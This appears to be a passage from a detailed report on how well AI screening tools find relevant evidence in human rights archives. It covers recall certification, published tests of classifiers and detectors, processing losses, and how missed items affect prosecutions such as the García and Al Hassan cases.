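The certifying rules have the advantage of needing only a ranking, so the scores need not be true probabilities. Lewis and colleagues note that a team can apply their rule to any ranking, including one from a classifier. If the model uses only four or five grades, though, thousands of items share each grade, and the team has to include or discard all the items in a grade together or break the ties at random.

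Other recent proposals offer no certified recall. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) recommends accepting automated decisions only when the models are unanimous, sending disagreements to people and checking a sample of the unanimous decisions. This is sensible, but models can make the same mistake, and only the sample can show how often they do. Bin-Hezam (2025), in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, trained software to decide when to stop for a range of recall targets. It did well on six benchmark collections, but may not do as well on an archive unlike the ones it trained on.

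### Stopping when the question is answered

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, drop the recall target, noting that recall treats all relevant documents as equally valuable, although a few may settle the question. They studied reviews of medical test accuracy. Their better rule stops when the estimated accuracy is more than one margin of error above or below the level that matters for the decision. Across 135 questions, it led to the same conclusion as the full evidence 97% of the time for false positive rates, after finding 31% of the relevant studies, and 93% of the time for sensitivity, after finding 42%.

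This would suit an investigator with fifty videos of one air strike, who may not need the last forty. It is much riskier as a way to end an investigation of a suspect. The medical studies all measured the same quantity, so each new one made the estimate steadier, whereas a single document can overturn a criminal case. A team that stops once the evidence of guilt looks sufficient may never reach the duty roster that places the suspect in another city.

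*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also weighs the cost of more reading against the value of a better decision, and criticises certifying rules for ignoring the cost of reaching their targets. To use such a method, someone would have to put a numerical value on the harm from a wrong decision.

### When the assumptions fail

The binomial rule's arithmetic is exact, but it depends on conditions that an atrocity archive may not meet, including a random sample of relevant items. Finding 14 relevant items by random sampling takes a lot of work, so investigators may want to use 14 they already know. Repke and colleagues assumed in their simulations that experts could supply relevant records this way. But well-known documents tend to be legible and easy to search for. If 40% of the relevant items are scans that the software ranks last, and all 14 known items are typed,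 the review could reach all 14 while recall is still below 60%.

Even a random sample certifies only overall recall. If one relevant item in twenty is exculpatory, a sample with 14 relevant items has a 49% chance of containing no exculpatory ones. The review could then reach its recall target and stop, having missed every exculpatory item.

The labels must also be right. Lewis and colleagues warn that a single labelling error can have large consequences when a review has to reach every sampled item marked relevant. Suppose experts read 14,000 random items, of which 14 are relevant, and wrongly mark one in a thousand of the others as relevant. About 28 items are then marked relevant, half of them wrongly. If the software ranks the mislabelled items no better than chance, reviewers will have to read about 93% of the archive to reach all 28. Rereading the 28 would quickly expose the errors.

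The opposite mistake takes less reviewing but is more dangerous. If 30% of the relevant items are scans that the experts can't read and the software ranks last, the only relevant items identified in the sample will be readable ones. The guarantee of 80% recall would then cover only the readable items, and the review could find as little as 56% of all relevant items.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari offer a partial correction for samples of discards. It works only if the experts recognise at least 80% of the relevant items of every kind. The team can then divide its upper bound on elusion by 0.8, so a bound of 1% becomes 1.25%.

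Lewis and colleagues count a document as found once a reviewer has opened it, even if the reviewer then marks it not relevant. If a review reaches 80% of the relevant items and its reviewers recognise 59% of those, the average in Grossman and Cormack's 2011 study, it identifies 47% of all relevant items. A team can account for both unopened and misjudged items by counting a sampled item as found only when a reviewer who doesn't know it is in the sample marks it relevant. It would then need a larger sample that tolerates some misses, because reviewers who each recognise 90% of relevant items would have only a 23% chance of recognising all 14.

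The definition of relevance must also stay the same. Investigators learn new names and places as they read, so a page that seemed irrelevant in January may matter in June. If the definition changes, the sample is still random, but its labels are out of date. The experts have to reread all 14,000 items, because some they rejected may now be relevant.

Finally, the collection must be complete before the team draws its sample. Items that arrive later had no chance of selection, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Lewis and colleagues left growing collections and disagreement among experts to future work. If the review found 80% of the relevant items in the original collection, and later deliveries hold a tenth of all relevant items, overall recall could be as low as 72% until somebody reviews the new material. A separate guarantee for the new items needs its own sample. The Myanmar mechanism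 added more than 91,100 items in its latest reporting year. If one in a thousand of those were relevant, certifying 80% recall for that year's material could require reading up to about 14,000 randomly chosen items.

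## How have screening tools for human rights evidence been tested?

Developers have published only a handful of tests of screening tools for human rights evidence. Most used items chosen for the test, so they show whether a tool can recognise typical examples. They rarely include a random sample of what the tool set aside, so they provide little evidence of how much it would miss in a real archive.

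### Chat messages from perpetrators' phones

The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) is a non-profit that applies statistics to evidence of abuses. It worked with a law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, on about 360,000 Spanish-language chat messages from the phones of people who had committed a serious human rights crime. Analysts looked for about 40 themes, such as references to violence or coordination with informers. They had read about 33,000 messages, of which roughly 3,000 touched on at least one theme.

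HRDAG trained a model on these labels to score every message for each theme. The model used simple facts about each message, such as its length and date, along with groups of words that tend to occur together and groups of people who tend to talk to each other. The analysts received the scores in a spreadsheet they could sort by theme, so the tool ranked the messages without discarding any.

HRDAG tested the ranking using AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots the share of relevant messages found against the share of irrelevant ones read as a reader works down the ranked list. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen relevant message scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random order about 0.5.

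AUC was above 0.9 for most themes on labelled messages that HRDAG had kept out of the training. But the analysts had not chosen messages to label at random. Hundreds or thousands of labelled messages came from some conversations and none from others, so the test gave little evidence of performance on conversations nobody had opened. HRDAG therefore selected just under 1,100 more messages, partly at random and partly to cover different score ranges, and asked the analysts to label them. AUC on these messages was lower, between 0.77 and 0.87 depending on the theme, which HRDAG considered acceptable.

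An AUC doesn't give a recall figure, because recall depends on where the reader stops. A simple model shows what the drop could cost. If the scores of relevant and irrelevant messages follow two bell curves of equal width, analysts who want 95% of the messages on a theme would have to read this much irrelevant material:

| AUC | Share of irrelevant messages read to reach 95% recall |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 43% |
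| 0.87 | 52% |
| 0.77 | 73% |

For a rare theme in 360,000 messages, 73% is more than 260,000. If the analysts stopped after reading half of the irrelevant messages, they would miss about 15% of the relevant ones. An AUC of 0.77 is good enough for analysts sorting a spreadsheet to find leads, but it would be a poor basis for leaving the bottom half unread.

Some of the drop may come from the sample. Including extra messages from certain score ranges can make a test set's AUC differ from that of the whole collection unless the team weights the results, and HRDAG's published code for its combined curve applies no weights. Still, HRDAG found a weakness in its first test and ran a second one to measure it, which few developers of such tools have done.

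The test also covers only the more common themes. HRDAG built no model for a theme with fewer than 100 relevant messages among those the analysts had labelled, because there were too few examples to train one. Many themes had only a few. The spreadsheet contained no scores for themes without a model, so the analysts had to rely on ordinary searching.

### Police files and the 2.6 million low-scoring pages

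A second project from the same group reports a recall figure. *Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely* (Andrews, 2026) describes a tool that searches about 2.8 million pages of police records for the first page of notices telling officers they are under internal investigation. Many of the files are scans in which several documents run together. Californian police agencies must give an officer this written notice when they open an investigation. It dates the investigation, lists the allegations and shows that the officer is their subject rather than a witness.

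Two commercial language models labelled most of the training pages. GPT-4o-mini proposed a label from each page's text, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the label against the text and an image of the page. The team then trained a much smaller classifier, which fits in one megabyte, and ran it on the whole archive. For the final test, the team trained the classifier on 1,186 pages that Claude had labelled and tested it on 462 pages that people had checked.

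Recall was 0.927 and precision was 0.727. The published metrics imply that the classifier found 101 of the 109 notices among the 462 pages and wrongly flagged 38 of the other 353 pages. With only 109 notices, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 86% to 97%. The human reviewers did not label the pages blind, because they could see GPT-4o-mini's label and reasons when deciding.

The classifier gives each page a score from 0 to 1. In the test, no page that scored below 0.1 was a notice, and Andrews suggests that a team could reject such pages automatically. About 91% of the archive, or 2.6 million pages, scores below 0.1.

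The test is far too small to support that. Of the 353 pages that weren't notices, 38 scored above 0.5, so at most 315 can have scored below 0.1. Even if all 315 did, and were a random sample of the archive's 2.6 million low-scoring pages, the rule of three means that up to about 24,000 of them could still be notices. By comparison, only about 1,600 pages in the archive score above 0.9.

Even the limit of 24,000 isn't valid, because the pages were not a random sample. Notices are rare, so the team first searched each page for words and phrases typical of them, such as "internal affairs" or "this is to inform you", and drew more heavily from pages with many matches. It also capped the number of pages from any one county. Andrews says that the results describe the labelled pages and are not an estimate for the whole archive.

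This selection probably made the irrelevant pages in the test harder than usual. About 11% of them scored above 0.5, whereas fewer than 9% of all pages in the archive score above 0.1. The selection may also have made the notices easier, because it tends to exclude the ones the classifier is most likely to miss. If a bad scan garbles the text of a notice, the page matches few of the phrases and is less likely to enter the test. The classifier also relies on words, so it would probably give the same page a low score.

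A random sample of the low-scoring pages would fix this. If reviewers read 3,000 of them from the page images and found no notices, the limit would fall to about 2,600. Until someone does that, it is safer to use the scores to order the pages, as Andrews recommends.

### Language models and Telegram posts

Telegram channels carry a large share of the public reports from the war in Ukraine. In June 2026, the investigative group Bellingcat published a guide to ranking Telegram posts by how likely they are to document civilian harm, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *How to Use AI to Help Find Civilian Harm*. Researchers have tested language models on a similar task, although the models are now old.

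Nemkova, Ubani and Albert (2025), in *Comparing LLM Text Annotation Skills*, used 1,000 posts, nearly all in Russian, of which 517 referred to a human rights violation. Two native speakers labelled each post. They disagreed on 184, and a third person with relevant expertise decided those. The table shows some of the results with English instructions. The last column follows from the published figures:

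| Model and prompt | Recall | Precision | Share of other posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 92% | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-4, with examples | 79% | 86% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | 95% | 61% | 65% |
| Llama 3, with examples | 98% | 52% | 97% |

Llama 3, a very small open model, has the highest recall in the table because it flagged almost everything. Adding examples to GPT-4's prompt made it more selective, and the number of missed posts rose from about 41 to about 109. Overall accuracy stayed at 82%, so a team that checked only that figure wouldn't have noticed the increase.

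Half of the test posts referred to violations, so precision was much higher than it would be in most archives. If only 1% of a million posts were relevant and GPT-4 made errors at the same rates, it would find 9,200 of the 10,000 relevant posts and wrongly flag about 275,000 others, giving a precision of about 3%.

A later test by some of the same researchers found lower recall. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) compared six models on Telegram posts and on English news reports about attacks on human rights defenders. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini Flash 2.0 missed about 28% to 35% of the relevant items, and GPT-4.1-mini missed about 45%. These models were newer than GPT-4, but they also flagged items much less readily, wrongly flagging only about 4% to 8% of the irrelevant ones. Their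 lower recall may therefore reflect a stricter threshold for flagging more than a weaker ability to tell relevant items from irrelevant ones.

The same paper reports recall above 85% for the stronger models when the instructions were in Lingala or Burmese, but doesn't explain how this fits with the higher miss rates. The researchers translated only the instructions. The posts and news reports stayed in Russian, Ukrainian and English, so the results don't show how well the models can read Burmese messages.

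The F1 scores of two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, varied by about 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the language of the instructions. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. This variation matters to organisations that have to run a model on their own machines because they can't send confidential evidence to a commercial service. Better open models have since come out, but an organisation would still need to test the one it uses in the languages of its own archive.

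### Weapons in photographs and videos

A detector for a particular weapon usually needs thousands of training images, and few may exist. *Objects of violence* (Kermode, Akturk and colleagues, 2020) describes how Forensic Architecture, a research group that investigates state violence, dealt with this shortage for the Triple-Chaser, a tear gas grenade. The group built a 3D model of the grenade and rendered 700 detailed images and 20,000 simpler ones, varying features such as the camera angle and the dirt on the metal. It then tested three kinds of machine learning model on a small set of real photographs.

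Training with these synthetic images improved the results. The paper reports them as a graph of AUC, which doesn't show what share of the grenades a detector would miss at a given cut-off. Kermode and colleagues argue that accuracy alone is a poor measure, because investigators start with the highest-scoring images and continue until the predictions stop being right. They would prefer studies of investigators using the tool. Such studies would be useful, but stopping rules of this kind often ended reviews too early in the simulations described above.

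The paper also describes two real investigations. A trained researcher had spent a week finding 173 images of the grenade online, and the software scanned the same sources in a couple of hours. Kermode and colleagues report the time saved but not how many of the 173 images the software found. That count would have been a simple first test of recall, although images that a person has already found may be easier to detect than the rest.

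The second investigation concerned the Russian military presence in Ukraine in 2014. An experienced researcher had worked full-time for three weeks and collected 37 relevant videos. The team then used a few search terms to download about 600 videos and had the software rank them by how many of their frames seemed to show a tank. In less than 20 minutes, the same researcher found two new videos that proved instrumental. This is good evidence that a skilled researcher misses relevant videos and that software can help find them, but it doesn't show how many relevant videos the software ranked low. The software also looked at only one frame per second, so it could miss a tank that was visible for less than a second.

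The VFRAME project has published counts of the items its detector missed. *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance* (Harvey and LeBrun, 2023) describes its detector for the 9N235/9N210, a cluster submunition common in the war in Ukraine. VFRAME scanned a real one, rendered over 10,000 training images and made 3D-printed replicas to photograph outdoors. The detector found 2,076 of the 2,099 examples in the test images (98.9% recall), missed 23 and raised 63 false alarms.

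| Source of test images | Examples |
|---|---|
| Replicas and real submunitions together | 722 |
| Replicas only | 606 |
| Real submunitions without explosives | 727 |
| Social media | 44 |

Investigators would use the detector mainly on images from social media, which supplied only 2% of the examples. The published totals don't break down the 23 misses by image source, so recall on the 44 social media examples could be anywhere from 48%, if all the misses were among them, to 100%, if none were. VFRAME also chose not to detect submunitions that had lost both nose and fins, because what remains looks like any metal tube. That choice avoids many false alarms, but an investigator may want to see such debris after an attack.

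Harvey and LeBrun themselves warn that the figures depend entirely on a test set that is not public. They argue that developers can too easily claim high success rates until there are recognised benchmarks, and they propose a committee to certify those benchmarks. They add that VFRAME can't simply release its images because pictures from the field could reveal sensitive locations.

In a 2022 pilot, VFRAME detected more than 1,000 videos showing another cluster munition, the RBK-250, in an archive of over 3 million videos from Syria, according to the arts and technology organisation Ars Electronica. No team could have watched the whole archive, so these finds are valuable however many videos the detector missed. To support a claim of 75% recall, people would also have to watch about 27,000 random videos from the rest of the archive and find no RBK-250 in any of them.

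Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes a similar detector for UK-made cluster munitions. Investigators were using it to save time while its developers were still measuring its accuracy. Experts had to verify every video it flagged, which removes false alarms but doesn't find videos the detector missed.

### Photographs from the Damascus Dossier

In December 2025, the German broadcaster NDR and the ICIJ published the Damascus Dossier, an investigation into the torture and killing of prisoners under the Assad government. It drew on roughly 100,000 leaked photographs, many of them duplicates. The regime had digitally added a white label to most of the photographs, with Arabic text such as the victim's number and the military or police unit responsible. *The Damascus Dossier*, a technical account on the website of GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, explains how a team extracted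 this information without looking at every picture.

The software first collected dates and other details from the image files and folder names. It then searched each photograph for a label by spreading out from white pixels until it reached a boundary. Early versions missed labels that contained a lot of text, so the team adjusted the rules for the size of the box and the share of white inside it. Finally, the software cropped the label and read the Arabic.

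When the tool found no label, the review interface showed a blurred version of the photograph, just clear enough for a person to see whether it contained a white rectangle. This let people check for missed labels without seeing the details of a dead body. If they had time, they could check every undetected image rather than a sample. The method works because a white rectangle is visible at a glance, so it can't be used for documents that someone has to read. It also doesn't help with photographs that have no label but matter for another reason.

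Reading the labels caused more trouble. The team couldn't let the data leave its own machines, and the first text-recognition program it tried was unreliable for Arabic, especially when the text was underlined. The team switched to Apple's software, which ran on a local computer, but the results were still poor, mainly because a language-correction feature favoured real words over random-looking strings and so corrupted prisoners' numbers. Turning the feature off and limiting the characters the software could recognise greatly improved the results.

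One misread digit can keep a photograph out of a search for that prisoner. The software displayed its text beside an image of the label and saved any corrections reviewers made. A team that also keeps the original readings could compare them with the corrections to calculate an error rate. GIJN doesn't report that rate or how many labels people found in the blurred images.

### Losses before the tool scores anything

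A text classifier can't find a page whose text has been lost. Suppose an archive contains 1,000 relevant pages, and scanning and text recognition produce usable text for 500 of them. The classifier then flags 70% of those, or 350. Testing the classifier only on readable pages would give a recall of 70%, but end-to-end recall is 35%.

As with keyword filters in civil discovery, the stages multiply because each one works only on what the previous one passed on:

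end-to-end recall = share of relevant items that survive processing × share of those that the tool flags × share of those that reviewers recognise

Even small losses add up. With five stages that each keep 95% of the relevant items, end-to-end recall is 77%.

Each share has to be measured on the relevant items that reached that stage. A supplier's figure for clean documents is unsuitable because pages that survive a bad scan often contain errors that make them harder to translate and classify. An average can also hide large differences. If half of the relevant pages are typed and half are handwritten, a survival rate of 50% could mean nearly all the typed pages survived and almost none of the handwritten ones did.

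The multiplication assumes that an item has only one route to an investigator. In the Damascus photographs, folder names often contained dates and military or police units, so searching the folder names could find a picture even if the software had misread its label. Two routes that each find 70% of the relevant items would together find 91% if their failures were independent. Routes that depend on the same extracted text offer much less protection, because one bad scan can make them all miss the same item.

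The Just Security article, by the head of information systems at the Syria mechanism, gives the fullest public account of these stages. No text-recognition program can make up for a poor scan, and organisations often have to rescan whole collections at great expense. Older transcription programs needed very clear audio and worked best with one speaker and one language. Newer ones can handle background noise and several speakers, and detect the language automatically.

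Tools still support some languages better than others, and the article warns that conflicts may be under-investigated if most of the evidence is in a poorly supported language. Speech recognition may also work less well for some speakers. *The Use of AI at the ICC* (Opinio Juris, 2023), a legal commentary, raises this concern about the transcription and translation tools that the ICC prosecutor planned to use, citing speech recognition software trained on male voices. If such software garbles women's testimony more often, a text classifier will miss more of it, even if the classifier treats all text alike.

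To measure these losses, a team has to start from the originals. People who know the language label what is relevant in random samples of page images and recordings. The team can then follow each relevant item through the system and record where any are lost. If the labelers see only the extracted text, they will probably mark a garbled page as irrelevant, and the team will count it as a correct discard.

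### What official bodies have published

Neither the ICC prosecutor nor the UN mechanisms for Syria and Myanmar appear to have published an error rate for the AI tools they use on evidence. Their publications about the tools mostly describe their purpose and the amount of material.

The ICC prosecutor's OTPLink platform is part of Project Harmony, a wider upgrade meant to help the office review and disclose more evidence using cloud-based tools. The announcement of OTPLink includes detailed assurances about the chain of custody (the record of who has handled a piece of evidence) but no figures on how accurately the AI sorts evidence.

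The IIMM says it uses AI to fill gaps in its capabilities and to cope with the growing volume of evidence. Its weapons and insignia platform covers 5 million photos and videos, but that figure measures only how much the software has searched. To judge how much it misses, a reader would also need to know how many weapons people found in a random sample of the images in which the software detected nothing.

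Staff at the Syria mechanism developed a method for comparing text-recognition tools on documents in several languages, with different fonts and of varying quality. According to the Just Security article, this helped them choose their tools, and other organisations could use the same method, but the article gives no results. The mechanism therefore tested at least one stage of its processing, and the other bodies may have unpublished tests.

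Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold evidence and test images, but a weaker reason to withhold totals, such as how many discarded items people checked and how many of those were relevant. Without these totals, defence lawyers, survivors and the governments that pay for this work cannot judge how much the tools miss.

Any figures would also need regular updating. Anderson (2026) reports in *US sanctions* that the ICC needs to move away from American technology because of pressure from the sanctions. The prosecutor's office would have to test any replacement tools from scratch.

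## When does a missed item become an unpunished crime?

The harm from a missed item depends on what it would have proved and whether anything else in the archive proves it too, as with the fifty air-strike videos and the single signed page described earlier. Missing 20% of the relevant items therefore does not mean that 20% of the crimes go unpunished.

### Proving the crime and proving who was responsible

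International investigators distinguish crime-base evidence, which shows that criminal acts took place, from linkage evidence. In *International Criminal Investigative Collection Planning, Collection Management and Evidence Review*, Brown and Wiley (2020) define crime-base evidence as evidence that proves the physical elements of an offence, such as the fact that a torture victim was in the torturer's custody. They define linkage evidence as evidence that proves the mental elements, such as intent, and whatever the law requires to hold a particular person responsible. For a commander, that can include effective control over the troops who committed the crime.

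According to Brown and Wiley, investigators almost always prove the crime base but often fail to prove the link. Both work for the Commission for International Justice and Accountability (CIJA), which collects evidence for prosecutors, and both are harsh critics of the ICC prosecutor's office. They suggest that a good investigation of senior suspects should devote only about a tenth of its resources to the crime base. In their experience, teams devote far more, partly because victims and eyewitnesses are easier to find than proof of who gave the orders. A tool trained on such a team's past choices could learn to rank descriptions of violence above radio logs and staff lists.

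A court can accept that a crime took place and still acquit the accused because too little evidence links him to it, as the ICC's 2024 judgment on Al Hassan shows. He was a senior member of the Islamic Police in Timbuktu when armed groups held the city in 2012. The judges, who had 13,275 items of evidence before them, convicted him of torture and other crimes but acquitted him of rape, sexual slavery and forced marriage. ICC's *Questions and answers* (2024) explains that they accepted that certain crimes of sexual violence had taken place, but found too little evidence that he was responsible. WIGJ's *Statement on the Al Hassan Trial Judgment* (2024), from a women's rights group, contrasts the acquittal with the evidence of his pivotal role in the police force. Neither account suggests that software lost the missing evidence, which may never have existed.

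For other incidents, prosecutors had his signature. The ICC's *Updated self-contained set of charges and convictions* (2024) lists the public whipping of three couples. The charges cite his presence, his part in a security cordon and his signature on the police report about one couple. If a triage tool had missed that report, prosecutors could still have relied on his presence.

The link may also come from an insider witness. *Insider witnesses and international criminal justice*, a summary from the Dutch research institute NSCR, describes insiders as the source of critical evidence against higher-level perpetrators. But NSCR's *Insider Witness Assessments* (2021) reports that judges dismissed half of the insiders at the ICC, and that they looked mainly at whether other evidence supported or contradicted the testimony. A dull staff list that places an insider in the building he describes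 may therefore determine whether judges believe him, and if a tool discards the list, the case may lose his testimony too.

### The policemen nominated for medals

On 18 February 1984, Guatemalan security forces shot and abducted Edgar Fernando García, a union leader, in Guatemala City. His family never saw him again. In 2005, officials inspecting a munitions store came across the archive of the former National Police. In Chance's *Speaking Stats to Justice*, Daniel Guzmán, a statistician who studied the archive, puts its size at about 80 million sheets. Researchers gathered 667 documents about García's disappearance.

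*27 Years Later, Justice for Fernando García* (Doyle and Willard, 2011) describes the most important documents. A plan dated the day before the abduction assigned zone 11 of the city, where police seized García, to the Fourth Corps of the National Police for "cleansing operations". A logbook page put the same corps in that zone between 9 a.m. and noon on the day of the abduction. These pages identified the unit, and the men were identified in a three-page award nomination. It proposed medals for four policemen for an encounter with "two subversives" (García had been with a companion) at a market in zone 11 at 11 a.m. that day. In 2010 a court convicted two of the four policemen and sentenced each to 40 years in prison.

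A triage tool could easily have discarded that nomination. It describes a kidnapping as brave police work, and its value becomes clear only when someone compares its date, time and place with those of the abduction. A search for victims' names or a classifier trained on reports of abductions might give it a low score. Sampling would not have helped much either, since a random sample of 34,000 sheets from the archive would have had about one chance in 800 of including any of the nomination's three pages.

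Nobody can say whether the two men would have gone free without the document mentioning the proposed award. The court also heard eyewitnesses, and there may have been more than one such document, since Guzmán refers to "documents".

The case against the police chief, Bol de la Cruz, drew on a different kind of linkage evidence. He had claimed to know nothing of the disappearance, but The Independent reports that he signed a letter praising the officer who ordered arrests at that spot on that date. At his trial in 2013, prosecutors also used an analysis of thousands of records sent between his office and his subordinates. HRDAG's *Guatemala's Bol de la Cruz Found Guilty* (2013) reports that these records showed the chain of command was working when police seized García. Losing a random fifth of them would hardly have changed that conclusion, but losing most of one department's records could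 have made the chain of command look broken.

### How much protection do extra items give?

Suppose a tool has 80% recall and its misses are independent, so that missing one item makes it no more likely to miss another. It loses an incident completely only if it misses every item about that incident:

chance of losing the incident = (1 − recall)^(number of items)

The chance of losing an incident is 20% if it has one item, 4% if it has two, and 0.8% if it has three. Among 1,000 incidents, the tool would lose about 200 if each had one item, but about eight if each had three.

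This assumes that any one of the items is enough. If judges want a second item to confirm the first, investigators need at least two of the three, and the chance of failure rises from 0.8% to about 10%.

Items that prove different facts give no such protection. In the García case, the plan showed which unit was assigned to the zone, the logbook showed when it was there, and the nomination showed who took part. If a case needs three facts and the archive has one document for each, a tool with 80% recall finds all three only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A case against a commander often depends on such a chain, because prosecutors have to prove that he held the post, that his orders reached the unit and that the unit committed the crime.

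Investigators can do better than 51% if one item helps them find the next. An investigator who has read the logbook page knows the unit and the date, and can search the discard set for both.

### When one fault hides every copy

In practice, misses are seldom independent. If all three items about an incident are in a dialect the tool can't handle, it will probably miss all three. In the extreme case, the tool finds either everything about an incident or nothing, and the chance of losing the incident stays at 20% however many items there are.

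The middle column below shows a mixture in which a shared fault hides every item related to 10% of the incidents, and random errors hide about 11% of the items related to the rest. Overall recall is 80% in all three columns.

| Items about the incident | Lost if misses are independent | Lost if about half the misses share a cause | Lost if all misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
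| 2 | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10% | 20% |

In the mixture, a second item helps a lot but further items help very little, because they protect only against the random errors.

In the case of Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer tried in Koblenz, Germany, a German police inspector testified that CIJA had sent him three documents Raslan signed in 2012, according to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre. Having three documents instead of one would not protect against a miss if all three were the same kind of form and the triage tool couldn't read it.

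Euphemism can have the same effect. In an intercepted call from the time of the Srebrenica massacre in 1995, the Bosnian Serb officer Ljubiša Beara said he had "3,500 parcels still to distribute". Prosecutors argued that "parcel" meant a Muslim prisoner and "distribute" meant murder, according to IWPR, a non-profit that covered the trials. A tool that doesn't recognise the code could miss every message that uses it. People can also disagree about what such words mean. SENSE's *New Interpretation of the Word ‘Parcels’* reports that lawyers for another officer said "parcels" in a different intercept meant units that had come to help a brigade.

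Damage to paper also tends to affect related documents together. Guzmán describes the Guatemalan police archive as full of mouldy, rotting pages, some tied in bundles and others scattered on the floor. If water ruins a bundle from one police station, it may ruin the order, the logbook and the report of the same arrest. Just Security notes that no existing technology can translate a badly garbled text, so a translation tool would not give investigators a second chance to find such a page.

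A tool may also be unsuited to a whole type of crime. *New Study Warns* (2026), an announcement of research by Sara Kendall, Jennifer Burrell and Kamari Maxine Clarke, gives the example of satellite monitoring in Nigeria, which shows burned settlements well, while abductions are much harder to see. More images of the same area would not change that.

One advantage of shared faults is that a team can often correct them together. An investigator must first find one rejected message and recognise that "parcels" may mean prisoners, but a search for the word can then bring back every other message that the tool rejected for the same reason.

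### What an average can hide

Suppose an archive has 2,000 relevant items, of which 1,900 concern killings and beatings and 100 concern sexual violence. A tool finds 1,595 of the first group and five of the second. Its overall recall is 80%, but it missed 95% of the evidence of sexual violence.

The lowest recall for a group that is compatible with a given overall figure is:

lowest group recall = 1 − (1 − overall recall) ÷ (group's share of the relevant items)

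If the result is zero or less, the tool could have missed every relevant item about the group. At 80% overall recall, this is possible for any group with up to 20% of the relevant items. At 95%, it is still possible for a group with 5% of them. Guaranteeing 80% recall for that group would require 99% overall recall.

Sexual violence is especially prone to this problem. A forced marriage may appear in an armed group's files as a marriage, so a tool designed to detect violence may miss it. Training examples may also be scarce. HRDAG's model for chat messages gave no scores for themes with fewer than 100 labelled examples. *Biases in machine learning models and big data analytics* (2021) warns that such models can reinforce existing gender inequalities and distort the picture of events. If investigators then see few items about sexual violence, they may conclude that there was little of it and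 stop looking.

Some evidence suggests that the danger is smaller when people keep correcting the software. *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) reports simulated reviews of topics with several aspects, in which continuous active learning reached high recall on each aspect as well as overall. This is plausible because once reviewers have read most of the items on one aspect, items on another can rise to the top of the queue. But this works only if the review goes on long enough and the software can recognise the remaining items. The result also doesn't carry over to a model that labels the whole archive once without learning from the reviewers.

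### Measuring recall by incident, crime type and group

Recall by incident is the share of incidents for which the review found at least one relevant item, or as many as the case needs. It can differ greatly from ordinary recall. Suppose ten incidents have 50 videos each and 90 incidents have one document each. A tool finds 90% of each incident's videos and 10% of the documents. It has found 459 of the 590 items, a recall of 78%, but it has found at least one item from only 19 of the 100 incidents.

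A random sample of relevant items is a poor basis for measuring recall by incident unless the team weights it, because an incident with 50 videos is 50 times as likely to enter the sample as an incident with one document. A simpler method starts from a list of incidents compiled without the tool, for example from witness statements. The team draws incidents at random from the list, searches the archive by hand for each, and keeps those the archive covers. It then checks whether the review found anything about each one. By the binomial rule described earlier, finding all of 14 covered incidents would support a claim of at least 80% recall by incident, and finding all of 59 would support 95%. If true recall were near 80%, estimating it to within about five percentage points would take around 250 covered incidents.

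Each incident needs its own thorough search, even though those numbers look small, and the searchers may overlook the same items as the tool. The list is also likely to favour well-known events and may leave out an abduction that nobody witnessed.

Recall by crime type or victim group uses ordinary items but needs a separate sample for each category. A claim of 80% recall again takes at least 14 relevant items, all of which the review must have found. The difficulty is finding them. The table assumes that one item in 1,000 is relevant and that ten reviewers each read 300 items a day:

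| Category's share of the relevant items | Random items to read to find 14 | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14,000 | 5 |
| 20% | 70,000 | 23 |
| 5% | 280,000 | 93 |
| 1% | 1,400,000 | 467 |

To be 95% confident that the guarantees for all six crime types hold at once, the team needs 22 relevant items for each type instead of 14.

For a category with 5% of the relevant items, the team could instead certify 99% recall for the whole archive, which takes about as much reading (about 299,000 randomly chosen items). This would guarantee at least 80% recall for every category of that size or larger, but the tool would have to be almost perfect to pass.

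A much smaller test can't certify a tool, but it can show that the tool is failing badly. Suppose investigators already have ten documents about sexual violence from other sources and run the original scans through the tool. If its recall for such documents were 10%, it would have less than a 0.2% chance of flagging five or more. At 80% recall, the chance would be more than 99%.

### How much do trials depend on digital items?

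The most direct data on the use of digital evidence at the ICC come from word counts. Lecorps, Naili and colleagues (2026), in *How is Digital Evidence Used in the International Criminal Court?*, searched 756 hearing transcripts from three cases. The cases were against Al Hassan; former Ivorian president Laurent Gbagbo and a co-accused; and two leaders of a militia in the Central African Republic. The researchers counted "witness", "testimony" and "testimonial" as references to witness evidence, and words such as "video", "footage" and "Facebook" as references to digital evidence. They excluded misleading phrases, such as "Mr Witness" and "via video link".

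Words related to witnesses appeared in 98.4% of the transcripts, and words related to digital evidence appeared in 81%. No transcript contained digital words alone. Lecorps and colleagues suggest lawyers may use digital evidence mainly to support witnesses. If that is right, a missed video would more often weaken a witness's account than remove the only proof of a crime.

The figures only weakly support that reading. Only 12 transcripts contained no witness words, so at most 12 could have mentioned digital evidence alone. Lawyers spend much of a trial questioning witnesses, so the word "witness" will come up on almost any day in court, whatever the evidence. The court had also fully redacted about 12% of the pages, often to protect witnesses, so the counts probably understate references to testimony.

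The counts also omit much of the evidence this section discusses. The study classed paper documents as neither witness nor digital evidence, so a police report with Al Hassan's signature is counted only if someone uses one of the listed words when discussing it. Satellite images are missing too. The 81% therefore doesn't show how often a trial relied on items like those in an archive of scanned orders.

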